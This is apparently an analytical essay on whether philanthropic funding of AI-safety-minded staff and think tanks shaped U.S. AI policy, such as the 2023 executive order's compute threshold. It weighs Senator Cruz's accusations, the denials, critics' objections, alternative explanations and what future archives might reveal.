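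In July 2024, Cruz went further, arguing in a letter to the Commerce Department (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024) that large AI companies were "influencing the Biden administration’s AI policy from the inside". He pointed out that agencies had completed all the tasks due within 180 days of the order but had hired only 150 people for AI jobs, and asked who had done the work. His own letter suggests ordinary answers, such as giving existing employees extra duties. He also treated Moskovitz's funding as company funding, although Moskovitz was an investor in one AI company and ran none.

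In December 2023, Democratic and Republican leaders on the House science committee urged NIST to take care in funding AI safety research, according to the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence* (2023).

Those accused denied that donors had directed them. Buchanan told the Examiner that he had met every legal and ethical requirement and had taken direction only from Biden and his senior aides. He added that Trump had hired AI experts under the same law. RAND said its rules prevented any funder from influencing its analysis. Zwetsloot said Horizon did not choose applicants for their belief in long-term risks. A 2022 Open Philanthropy document casts some doubt on the early programme's neutrality. It sought people who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said applicants did not need any particular worldview.

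The Examiner itself noted that donors often support people who already agree with them. Open Philanthropy's 2019 explanation fits this description well, since it praised Matheny as unusually attentive to the risks of new technology. Neither the Examiner nor Politico reported that a donor had asked any of these people for a particular clause. Donors exerted influence by choosing whom to support. They gave people with certain concerns full-time jobs, training and contacts, while people with other concerns had fewer of these.

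Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that attention to speculative disasters would draw lawmakers away from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, feared that Congress would make only one attempt at AI policy and focus it on the wrong problem. RAND replied that people could discuss both kinds of risk at once.

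The executive order partly supports RAND's reply, because it covered discrimination, privacy and federal uses of AI as well as frontier models. Outside money had also paid for staff in the White House science office, which worked on algorithmic discrimination and published the Blueprint. The critics have a stronger case about Congress, where staff time was scarce and the network focused on catastrophic risk was better funded. But Congress passed no major law on either subject, so there is little sign that one displaced the other.

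### Other explanations for the same measures

Companies had their own reasons to support some rules. Raji argued that licensing would protect the leading developers, because few others could afford to comply. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson replied that rules for frontier models would burden only companies with vast resources. The companies disagreed about licensing. Altman asked Congress to require licences, while Anthropic's Jack Clark said in June 2023 that licensing "looks like picking winners".

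Self-interest explains the July commitments better than it explains the compute rule. The commitments let companies show they were responsible while giving up little. The compute rule gave the largest developers extra paperwork and did not require smaller competitors to get permission for anything.

National security officials also had their own interest in AI. Congress created a commission on AI and national security in 2018, the year before CSET opened. Pirate Wires credits the first Trump administration with starting the discussions that led to the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories. Even without Open Philanthropy, that interest would probably have produced some controls on chips and some work on biological weapons and hacking, but it is a less likely source of the self-replication test.

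Public alarm best explains the timing of these measures. Matheny and Buchanan had entered the White House in 2021, but the administration did not require reports on training runs or obtain testing pledges until after ChatGPT's release. The exception is the chip controls of October 2022, which came before ChatGPT but had strong support because of concern about China. The same network also helped create the public alarm. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement on extinction in May 2023, had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy in late 2022.

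### What might have happened without the preparation

Biden would very probably have issued an order on AI anyway. ChatGPT had made the subject urgent, and officials already had the Blueprint and the NIST framework to draw on. The order might have lacked a compute threshold, or directed the Commerce Department to set one later, and companies would probably not have promised to test for self-replication.

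The measures depended less on any one person or think tank than on the body of earlier work. *Frontier AI Regulation* included the figure of 10^26 operations, so an official could have found it there even if Alstott had never written to anyone. But without the previous five years of work measuring training compute, the drafters would have had no tested way to decide which models to cover.

The Trump administration is a partial comparison. It had rejected much of Biden's approach. Its main AI advisers included David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, whom Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes as Silicon Valley figures. It was also wary of people from the safety-minded companies. In April 2026 it dropped a plan to have a former Anthropic researcher direct the government's testing centre, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*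 (2026). Yet after Anthropic announced Mythos that month, officials turned to testing models before release, more for national security than out of fear of extinction, according to Fortune (2026).

This suggests that almost any government would want tests after seeing a sufficiently alarming model. Without the earlier work, testing might have arrived about three years later. But the comparison is imperfect, because in 2026 the administration inherited a testing centre and companies that were used to cooperating with it. A government starting from nothing would have had to improvise even more than Trump's officials did.

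Government files may hold better evidence about 2023. Dated drafts of the order would show when the compute threshold and the Defense Production Act first appeared, and margin comments might show who suggested them. Emails could establish whether officials asked RAND for text or RAND offered it. Cruz asked RAND in September 2024 to explain its role in detail, name the staff involved and list relevant meetings, according to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024). Full answers would help but would not cover what officials had planned before they heard from RAND.

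Staffing records are less complete. The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found in 2022 that the federal personnel office did not know how often agencies used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. Central records therefore cannot show how many of the government's AI advisers were lent or paid for by outside organisations.

Biden's presidential records become open to freedom of information requests in January 2030, but some confidential advice can stay closed until 2037. Memoirs may come sooner, and those by officials with no connection to CSET, RAND or the AI companies would be especially useful, because such officials have less reason to exaggerate or minimise the outsiders' part. The most revealing document would be a White House draft of section 4 written before RAND sent anything. If it already had a compute threshold, RAND probably did little more than refine the administration's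 plan.
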